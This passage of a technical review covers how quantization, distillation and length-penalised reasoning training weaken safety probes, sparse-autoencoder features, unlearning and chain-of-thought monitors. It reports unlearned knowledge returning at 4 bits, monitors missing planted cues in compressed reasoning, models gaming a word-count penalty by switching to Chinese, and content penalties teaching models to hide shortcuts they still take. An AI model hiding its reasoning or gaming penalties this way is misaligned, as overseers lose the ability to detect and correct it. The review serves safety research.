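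The original SDXL and its DMD2 student are compatible enough to be combined in a single run. Using SDXL for the first of four steps and the student for the rest improved FID from the student's 15.52 to 10.79, better than the 12.74 SDXL gets in 50 steps. It also restored the variety of images for a given prompt.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ziv and Sharif, who found that the "nudity" direction in two few-step models barely resembled the one in related full-step models. The reason may be that Ziv and Sharif compared the networks' final predictions, which have to change in distillation because the student must predict a long jump where its teacher predicted a short one. The internal representation of a concept can stay much the same while the last layers turn it into a different prediction. The two teams also studied different model families, so this explanation is untested.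 Sliders for age or smiles are also not safety tools, and the closest safety tool with measurements, concept erasure, worked less well on SD3.5 Turbo than on its teacher.

### Why one step can be easier to study than fifty

A guided 50-step run calls the network twice per step, producing 100 separate sets of activations. The same feature can have different effects early and late in the run. In the original SDXL, for instance, Surkov and colleagues found that features from one block began to affect the image later than features from another. To learn what a feature does in such a model, a researcher has to examine its effect at each stage of the run.

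A one-step generator produces an image in a single pass through its layers. The features in Turbo suggest that an early block sets the composition, a later one adds local details, and the last one studied fills in colour, texture and style. The role of a fourth block remains unclear. Other researchers had seen the same progression in ordinary diffusion models, but spread over denoising steps. Distillation appears to have compressed it into the network's layers, where researchers can trace it with existing tools for language models. Collecting data also takes less compute. Recording every pass for 1.5 million captions takes 1.5 million evaluations with one-step Turbo and 150 million with a guided 50-step model.

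Fewer steps do remove one way of seeing what the model is doing. At any step, the sampler can estimate the finished image by removing all of the predicted noise at once:

predicted image = (noisy image − σ × predicted noise) / α

Gandikota and Bau used these predictions for debugging. When they asked SDXL for a dog and a cat on a sofa, the finished image had only a dog, but a prediction from partway through the run included a cat's face. The sequence of predictions therefore shows when the cat disappeared. The distilled models set most of the layout in their first step, whereas the original model takes about 30% of its steps to do the same. A one-step run produces only one prediction, the finished image, so a researcher trying to find where the cat was lost would have to search the model's layers instead.

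### Rounding to a few levels

In the simplest version of quantization, the program takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute value, and spaces the allowed levels evenly up to it. For N bits:

step = largest weight / (2^(N−1) − 1)

rounded weight = step × round(weight / step)

Quantizing the weights 0.70, 0.32, −0.18 and 0.04 to 4 bits with a step of 0.70/7 = 0.1 gives 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and 0. At 8 bits the step is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055, so no weight changes by more than 0.003. Widely used methods improve on these evenly spaced levels. NF4, a 4-bit format, spaces its levels to suit weights that follow a bell curve, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the error from quantization.

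After quantization, every layer computes with slightly wrong weights and passes slightly wrong activations to the next. Suppose a probe has weights (0.5, 0.8) and raises an alarm when its score is above zero. On the activation (2.0, −1.0), it scores 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = 0.2 and raises an alarm. If quantization moves the activation to (1.9, −1.2), the score becomes 0.95 − 0.96 = −0.01, and the probe no longer raises one.

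That shift is 10% of the activation's length, which is a realistic size. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that NF4 moved the average activations of two language models by 7–11%, and that 8-bit rounding moved them by 2–3%. But the direction in the example is close to the worst possible, because it points almost exactly against the probe's weights. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would usually change the probe's score much less. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical effect would be about 1/64 of the worst case. Rounding errors are not random, so the real effect lies somewhere between the random case and the worst case, and a developer has to measure it.

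A new threshold fully repairs the probe if every activation shifts by the same amount. But a shift that varies between inputs can reorder harmful and harmless examples in the probe's ranking, which no threshold can correct.

### Features that change while quality scores stay flat

Developers usually judge a quantized model by its accuracy on standard tests or by its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Duan (2026) asked in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* whether a good score means the features inside the model are also intact.

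The experiment used two language models, Pythia-70M and the roughly 30 times larger Gemma-2-2B, each with a public sparse autoencoder trained at full precision. Duan rounded the models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits, left the autoencoders unchanged, and ran the full-precision and rounded models on the same text of up to 500,000 tokens. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its strength in the two versions across all the tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, and counted as degraded between 0.5 and 0.9 and damaged below 0.5.

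| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 8 bits, nearly all features survive. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improves even though almost a fifth of its features fall below the cutoff. A second perplexity measurement, which gives the model more context, also shows an improvement at 6 bits, where only half of Gemma's features survive.

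The improvement in Gemma's perplexity deserves some suspicion. Gemma's full-precision perplexity in the main test was about 459, compared with about 68 for the much smaller Pythia. Gemma read shorter blocks of text and has a different vocabulary, which explains part of the gap, but a difference this large suggests that the test was a poor fit for Gemma. In that case, a small disturbance could improve the score by accident. Pythia at 7 bits is a less dramatic but more reliable example. Its perplexity rose by 2.3%, which many developers would accept, yet 13.7% of the features had degraded.

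An overall score can stay flat while features change, either because errors cancel before they reach the output or because averaging over tokens hides them. If the output depends on the sum of two activations, a change from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.7, 1.3) leaves the sum at 3.0, but a detector that fires when the first activation exceeds 1.8 no longer fires. With averaging, if losing a feature adds 0.5 to the loss on the one token in a thousand where it matters, the average loss rises by 0.0005 and perplexity by 0.05%, which is too small to notice.

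Duan's measurements cover only features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, or 7,144 of 16,384 on Gemma. A feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour could easily be among those left out.

The survival rate also depends on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it would be 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded rather than lost, with only 1% of Pythia's and none of Gemma's falling below 0.5. Correlation can also miss changes in a feature's strength. If rounding halved a feature's strength on every token, the correlation would still be exactly 1, but an alarm set on that feature might stop triggering.

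Features with higher peak strength were more likely to survive quantization. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Four statistics from the full-precision model, including peak strength, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.97 on Gemma and 0.92 on Pythia. An overseer could therefore identify the features most at risk before quantizing the model.

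The results at 4 and 5 bits are probably weak evidence about good low-bit formats, because Duan used simple rounding, and a developer who saw perplexity rise by 46% would choose a better method. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* also covers just two small models. But perplexity also differs from other measures in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), which covers rounding activations as well as weights. Two settings for the model Qwen3-4B gave perplexities of 9.15 and 8.68, a difference of 5%, while their scores on one of the retrieval tests were 0.426 and 0.505, a difference of 19%.

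### More reassuring results, and what they measured

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of several models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that quantization barely changed the number of dead neurons, meaning neurons whose activation stays at or near zero on every input. They had expected that rounding might create more. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In Phi-2 the figures were 21.51% and 21.46%. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

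This rules out one crude kind of damage, but the number of dead neurons would stay the same even if every other neuron began responding to something else. Their other measurements changed more. They counted salient neurons, which contribute heavily to the model's answers, in three layers of each model. Mistral-7B had 1,487 at 16 bits and 1,113 at 4 bits, with the number in its first layer falling from 513 to 142. In Phi-2, the total rose from 966 to 1,104. A list of Mistral's important first-layer neurons made at full precision would therefore be a poor guide to the 4-bit model.

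Accuracy usually fell by 1–4%. But at 4 bits, Llama-2-7B lost 14% on recognising toxic comments, a task close to what a developer would use a monitoring model for. Phi-2 lost 17% at 8 bits on judging whether film reviews were positive, so even 8-bit rounding isn't always harmless. Singh and Sajjad conclude that they saw nothing drastic enough to discourage quantization. That is a reasonable judgement about the models' usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether interpretability tools built for the 16-bit versions still give accurate results on the quantized ones.

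Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether a model's sparse autoencoders still work after the model is compressed. They compressed the models by pruning, which sets weights to zero, and left quantization to future work. They removed half of the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and compared each model's original autoencoder with one trained from scratch on the pruned model. At one layer of Gemma, the original explained 86.7% of the variance in the running state, and the new one explained 88.3%. For the output of the attention component, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%. Training a new sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute and brought only a small gain.

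It is uncertain whether this carries over to quantization, but Duan provides partial evidence that it may. When Duan pruned the same two models just enough to match the perplexity of 6-bit rounding, pruning and rounding harmed largely the same features, with a correlation of 0.98 between the damage scores in both models.

The results are still in tension. Gupte and colleagues found that the dictionary worked well after they removed half of Gemma's weights, whereas Duan removed only 16% by a cruder method and found that just 39% of features survived. This is partly because they measured different things. A dictionary can reproduce an activation accurately with a different mixture of features than before, which would keep explained variance high but could cause an alarm attached to one particular feature to fail. The old dictionary may be good enough for exploring a compressed model, but using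 a single feature as a detector requires checking that feature.

### Suppressed knowledge that comes back

Quantization can also undo a developer's deliberate changes. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or copyrighted books. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied standard unlearning methods to models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the resulting models.

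One family of methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. The other, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats that text as a bad answer to avoid. Either can severely damage a model when used alone, so developers add a constraint to protect its other knowledge. They either continue training on text the model should keep or use a KL penalty to keep its predictions on that text close to the original model's. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

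| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

All four unlearned models appear to have forgotten the novels at full precision and at 8 bits, but at 4 bits three of them recite most of what the original model can at 4 bits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of unlearning methods with a constraint, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as simple rounding in their tests on the news articles.

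Their explanation starts with how little unlearning changes the weights, because developers use very small learning rates to protect everything else the model knows. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, with the paper's slightly different step formula, the levels are 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 8, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the levels are about 1.6 apart, so the same two values become 9.4 and 7.8, and most of the change remains. With levels 25 apart, a change of 2 would move only about 8% of evenly spread weights across a rounding boundary. At 4 bits, the quantized unlearned model is therefore almost the same network as the quantized original.

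Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, emphasize a different cause. They plotted how the loss changes as the weights move away from an unlearned model, and found that forgetting held only in a narrow region, while the model's other knowledge survived much larger movements. On this account, rounding pushes the model out of the narrow region. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights should also bring the knowledge back if the narrow region is the main cause, but should do much less if the main cause is that the two models round to the same values.

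Both teams also proposed fixes. SURE, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a larger learning rate so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding, and restricts them to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Wang and colleagues' method simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only selected layers. The table combines both teams' results on the news articles at 4 bits. The last three rows are averages over the four constrained methods. Scores should be low in the first two score columns and high in the last.

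| Model at 4 bits | Recites articles to forget | Answers questions on them | Answers questions on articles to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no repair | 31.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Unlearned with SURE | 20.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Unlearned with the method of Wang and colleagues | 22.0 | 31.2 | 35.1 |

Without a repair, the unlearned models are barely distinguishable from the original. Both repairs bring the first two scores close to those of a model that never saw the articles, which is the right target because even that model can answer some of the questions. But both repairs also destroy a good deal of knowledge the model was supposed to keep. With SURE, one model's truthfulness score also fell from 35.1 to 0.2 in a test on the novels, even before quantization, and Zhang and colleagues describe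 the method as very sensitive to its settings.

Three other papers from 2026 also report forgetting that survives 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the model and confines the unlearning to small adapters, which concentrates the change so that it is large enough to survive rounding. In one setting on the novels, this raised the 4-bit model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep from 50.2 to 58.1. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score on questions about the news articles by 9.4 points, but only to 28.8, below a retrained model's 35.4. *KUDA* (2026) also tested its method on hazardous knowledge, where forgetting held at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Unlearning can therefore survive quantization, but developers can't determine whether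 it will from a test at full precision.

### Probes and steering at low precision

A direct test would be to train a safety probe on the full-precision model, run it on the quantized one and compare the error rates. There seems to be no published test of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from steering, in which a developer adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. A simple probe can measure activations along the same direction.

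Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, calculated such directions separately at each precision for four models with 7–9 billion parameters. The 8-bit directions had a cosine similarity of 0.989–0.998 with the 16-bit ones. For the NF4 directions it was 0.945–0.990, a rotation of about 19 degrees at most. They did not test the 16-bit directions on the quantized models. *One Vector or Many?* tested quantized models with steering transferred from full precision and with steering fitted afresh, and reports that steering away from toxic text still worked in both quantized formats.

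A rotation of 19 degrees may not hurt a probe much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them to two kinds of successor, a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC stayed about the same. This is geometrically plausible, because a probe 35 degrees off still picks up 82% of the signal along the new direction, and one 19 degrees off picks up about 95%. If the noise doesn't grow, the probe's ranking of requests stays mostly the same.

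A probe that ranks prompts well still needs a threshold, and the thresholds in that work did not carry over even from one dataset to another. On one independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. These models were not quantized, so false alarms on a quantized model are not necessarily caused by rounding.

The evidence suggests that a probe will usually keep its ranking at 8 bits, and often at 4 bits in a good format. Single autoencoder features look more fragile. A probe combines many activations, so some of their rounding errors should cancel, whereas a weak feature registers only if it clears a cutoff. This comparison is loose because the studies used different models and kinds of rounding.

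### The audited version and the served version

The results of an audit at full precision may therefore not hold for a quantized version of the same model, whether they come from behavioural tests or from tools that read activations. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, NF4 cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% with no steering applied. In *One Vector or Many?*, NF4 raised the average toxicity of one model's text by 12%. The 8% rise in a second model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

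The surest remedy is to audit the exact weights and number format that users will get. If a developer has already audited the full-precision model, the most important claims to recheck are those about unlearning, because unlearning can fail almost completely at 4 bits while ordinary quality scores look normal. Rechecking a probe's ranking and threshold takes little compute. For a sparse autoencoder, the developer can compare the two versions of the model feature by feature on the same text, as Duan did, starting with the weak features and any that an alarm depends on. The text needs enough examples of the rare behaviour in question, or the relevant features will never activate.

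All of these experiments used open models with at most about 9 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is in any commercial system. Open models have no single served version to audit, because anyone can quantize the published weights in whatever format suits their hardware. The developer can still test the common 8-bit and 4-bit formats before release and state which of the audit's findings held in each.

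## Shorter written reasoning and what a monitor can still read

Quantization can break a probe because a probe depends on the exact values of a network's activations. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is less fragile, and it can read 300 tokens of reasoning as easily as 3,000. But shortening the reasoning may remove the sentence the monitor needed to detect a problem.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained three open models to reason more briefly. One model, Qwen3-8B, originally averaged 4,406 tokens of reasoning per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. After one kind of training it averaged 855, and its accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. Most of the original text therefore contributed little to its accuracy, but it may still have been useful to a monitor.

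### Three ways to reward brevity

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods that all use several answers to each problem. The methods differ in how length affects the score.

ThinkPrune stops generation at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the model, and gives a reward of 1 if the model has reached the correct answer by then and 0 otherwise. A correct answer of 500 tokens scores the same as one of 2,900, so the reward does not favor shortening an answer that already fits. Even so, Qwen3-4B's output on MATH-500 fell from 5,497 tokens to 1,061, far below its limit of 4,000. The limit probably matters most on the hard competition problems used in training, and the shorter reasoning then carries over to easier ones.

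L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens, and penalises any departure from it:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus α × |target − length|

If α were 0.001, a correct answer 200 tokens longer or shorter than the target would score 0.8. The user can choose a different target each time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

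The group length penalty, or GLP, compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. It adds a multiple of this length term to the score for correctness:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Suppose the model writes correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens. The lengths span 800 tokens, so the length terms are 0.5 − 0/800 = 0.5, 0.5 − 400/800 = 0, and 0.5 − 800/800 = −0.5. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, so its term would be 0 at 200 tokens and −0.5 at 1,000.

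GLP keeps penalizing longer answers, however short all the answers become. If training brought them all to between 180 and 220 tokens, the 220-token answer would still get −0.5, and the penalty for each extra token would be 20 times as large as before.

### Does the reasoning help predict the model?

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure something related: whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question and the original model's answer to it. It then guesses how the original model will answer a similar question, first without seeing the reasoning behind the original answer and then with it. The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

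NSG = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor gets 60 of 100 guesses right without the reasoning and 70 with it, NSG is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, or 25%. This means the reasoning provided a quarter of the possible improvement.

The maximum possible NSG is lower when a model gives different answers to the same question. If it gives its most common answer to each question only 80% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 80% of the time, and NSG can't exceed 50%, however informative the reasoning is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this maximum by drawing ten answers to each question.

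In six of the seven test sets, the task is to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The similar question describes another real person from the same data. The table shows NSG, in per cent, averaged over all seven.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| GLP | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
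| L1, target 512 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter text was not the main reason. With a target of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a general-knowledge test was only 10% shorter than the original model's, yet its NSG fell to 25.3%. With a target of 512 tokens, its reasoning was far shorter, but its NSG did not drop much.

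Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently. For example, the original Olmo model relied on blood glucose to answer the diabetes questions. It answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. With L1 and a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels, and a quarter for normal levels. Its NSG on this test fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed it reliably, and someone reading only the reasoning could not have noticed this.

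In 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, the lower ceiling on NSG explains more than half of the loss. The exceptions include Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets, where it explains only about a quarter and the reasoning itself seems to have become less useful. Across all 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at 0.46 with the change in length. Part of the correlation with consistency is built in, because inconsistency lowers the maximum NSG a model can reach.

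It is less certain that length pressure caused the inconsistency. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same mathematics problems without length pressure. They also used no KL penalty to keep the models close to their originals during training, so reinforcement learning alone might have made them less consistent.

The L1 models also became worse at math. With a target of 512 tokens, all three scored 68–69% on MATH-500, down from 89–92%. Olmo never learned to follow its length targets. When asked for 3,000 tokens, it wrote about 1,400 and scored 67%. L1 accounts for eight of the 11 losses in faithfulness, including the largest. Developers are more likely to deploy models like those trained with ThinkPrune or GLP, which kept MATH-500 accuracy within two points of the original or improved it. Three of the six settings that used these methods lost faithfulness.

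The reasoning also became less informative in the cases that matter most to an overseer, where a small change in the question changes the answer. Even the original models' reasoning was misleading in these cases, lowering the predictors' accuracy by 2–3 points. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk. Olmo's reasoning about the first patient dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose, so all three predictors wrongly predicted the same answer for the second. After training for brevity, the reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy on such cases by a further 3–8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

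### Can a monitor see what swayed the answer?

Predicting a model's behaviour in general from its reasoning is hard, but a monitor often has a narrower job, such as detecting whether something improper influenced an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by planting a cue in the question and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the cue had influenced the answer.

They used two kinds of cue. In the sycophancy test, the model advises on a matter with no single correct answer, and the context shows what the user would like to hear, either in a plain summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. In the medical test, an added sentence favours a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues chose it.

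Their measure, from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), accounts for the cued answers the model would have given anyway, even though no one can tell which ones those are. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The cue must then be responsible for at least 40 of every 60 cued answers, or two-thirds. If the monitor flags half of the cued answers, its detection score is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.

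The measure then reduces this score for false alarms. Say the monitor is correctly silent every time the cue is absent, and 81% of the time when the cue is present but the model gives a different answer. The final score is

monitorability = 0.75 × √(1 × 0.81) = 0.675

A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.

Sycophancy remained visible in the shortened reasoning. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still began by summarising the user's profile, and they kept the single sentence needed to show that it influenced the advice.

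The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with L1's 512-token target. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some reasoning stopped mentioning the cue. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. With Qwen3-4B, cases where the reasoning kept the cue but treated it as confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. In these cases, the model wrote that colleagues had "correctly" identified the condition. Saving tokens doesn't obviously explain this change, because agreeing with colleagues takes about as many words as deferring to them.

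The amount of compression relative to the original model predicted the damage better than the number of tokens left. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Relative compression may not fully explain the damage, though. On the general-knowledge test, GLP cut Olmo's reasoning to 590 tokens and L1's shortest target cut it to 783, yet L1 harmed monitorability more. Lengths may have differed on the medical questions, but L1's damage to the model's abilities could also have contributed.

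A monitorability score doesn't measure how often the cue changes the model's answer. In the sycophancy test, training rarely changed that rate much, and where it did, the models became less sycophantic. But some models became easier to mislead with medical cues. Training Qwen3-4B with the shortest L1 target made the influence of the claim about colleagues both stronger and harder to see. The claim raised the model's rate of choosing the wrong option by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 for the original model.

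### Why studies of length penalties disagree

Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier studies with different results. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words, although some models learned to reason in Chinese. Presumably the program counted words by the spaces between them, which Chinese text mostly lacks, so models could reduce the penalty by switching languages instead of shortening their reasoning. A monitor that reads only English might then be unable to follow it.

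When monitorability falls, a researcher could test whether the cause is just having less text. They would delete random sentences from the original model's reasoning until it was as short as the trained model's, then give both to the same monitor. If the monitor did equally badly on both, the shorter length would explain the loss. If it did worse on the trained model's reasoning, training must have removed or reworded the useful sentences in particular. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not run this comparison.

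Differences in the amount of compression can explain some of the disagreement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the same L1 training did little harm to Qwen3-4B's monitorability at a target of 3,000 tokens but a lot at 512, so a researcher who tested only one of these targets could have reached either conclusion, depending on which they chose.

How much a monitor can detect also depends on the hint. In the sycophancy test, the question had no correct answer, so the user's preference was an obvious thing to discuss. With a medical cue, a clinical argument can support the same option, so the model can leave out the cue and still write something plausible. Hidden goals in long tasks may be harder still to detect, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test these because the models they could train were too weak to complete such tasks reliably.

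The monitor here, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was given the exact wording of the planted cue and only had to judge whether the reasoning treated it as an influence. A monitor in real use would seldom know in advance what to look for, so these scores may be too optimistic. On the other hand, in the sycophancy test the monitor had to decide against an influence whenever it was unsure. OpenAI designed its evaluations to compare monitors as well as the models they watch, since a more capable monitor might extract more from the same text.

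The three models often responded differently to the same method. GLP raised faithfulness in Qwen3-8B but lowered it by about 9 points in Qwen3-4B and Olmo. All three models are small by current standards, and they learned to reason more briefly through adapters, with their original weights frozen. Fully training a much larger model could give different results.

Training for shorter reasoning can also change a model's behavior, as well as its monitorability. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports on Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics with a penalty on an answer's length relative to other answers in the group. The model became more inclined towards laziness and shortcuts, and refused more often on tasks involving fraud or deception. The post found no critically bad side effects overall. Still, if a model takes more shortcuts, a monitor that catches the same share of them will miss a larger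 number.

### Training for informative reasoning

If compression removes useful text, a developer can try to train the model to restore some of it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this without telling the model what a monitor will look for. They train it to raise the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

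For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. The program then calculates how probable each output is given its own reasoning, and how probable it is on average given each of the reasoning texts in the group:

reward = [ln p(output, given its own reasoning) − ln (average p over all the reasoning texts)] / length of output

Suppose there are four reasoning texts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 given the other three. The average is 0.25, so the term in brackets is ln(0.8 / 0.25) = 1.16. If the output were equally probable given all four, the term would be ln 1 = 0, because the reasoning would make no difference. The method relies on language models being able to calculate an output's probability with little compute, which few-step image generators generally can't do.

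Training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the texts, so that the model can't raise its average by improving reasoning that was already clear. It also has to prevent the model from inventing a private code, which could raise mutual information by always placing some harmless phrase in the reasoning before a certain output. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the output that follows a given piece of reasoning can drift from what the original model would have produced. They measure the drift with the χ² divergence, a relative of KL. The limit discourages the model from giving old words new meanings but still lets it write different reasoning.

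They tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the models used by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. They first trained it for 200 steps to reason more briefly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and then applied their objective. A language model scored each text from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a text with full coverage but a legibility of 1 scores √(4 × 1) = 2.

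| Test | Original score | Compressed score | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA, the model's token savings shrank by about a fifth, and it recovered more than half of the lost monitorability. The recovery was slightly larger, 60.8%, for the worst of four texts per question, which is encouraging because a monitor is most likely to fail on those. Recovery was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and AIME, a mathematics competition, which is not surprising because neither appeared in the training.

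The AIME result is also weak because the model lost 27.5% of its token savings to recover 23.6% of the lost monitorability, which is no better than if monitorability simply rose in proportion to length. Stopping the compression early might have worked just as well. After 100 of the 200 steps, only about 56% of the eventual loss had occurred on each test. Stopping there would have avoided the other 44%, which is less than the method recovered on GPQA, about the same as on MMLU-Pro and much more than on AIME. Which choice is better depends on how many tokens the model saves by step 100.

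All of these losses are small on a four-point scale. A judge's rating is also a different kind of evidence from the planted cues, because a model can write a complete and readable argument for an answer it chose for another reason. Anwar and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reasoning affected the answer. They had the model continue from increasingly long portions of its own reasoning and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

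In the original model, 41.9% of reasoning texts on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one such passage. Compression cut the average text from 71 sentences to 24, but the share fell only to 37.4%. The new training brought the share back to 41.9%, with an average of 35 sentences. Each percentage is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way, so the fall and the recovery could both be chance. Removing two-thirds of the sentences still seems to have left most of the influential reasoning in place.

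The objective also helped models that had not been compressed. Anwar and colleagues tested how well monitors could predict from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model's response to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, would be safe. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. A linear probe on the model's activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so the benefit extended to a tool that does not read text.

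More informative reasoning can take many more tokens. When the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B was given the training with the looser drift limit, its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 115. The added length is a form of monitorability tax, a drawback that a developer accepts to keep a model easier to monitor.

### Penalising length and penalising content

A length penalty encourages a model to shorten all of its reasoning. A penalty that depends on the reasoning's content is more dangerous for monitoring.

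Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task and takes the same shortcut in both, but mentions it in only one. If the developer penalises shortcuts based on the written reasoning, only the attempt that mentions the shortcut scores lower, so training favours the other. The model can then avoid the penalty by not writing about shortcuts, while still taking them.

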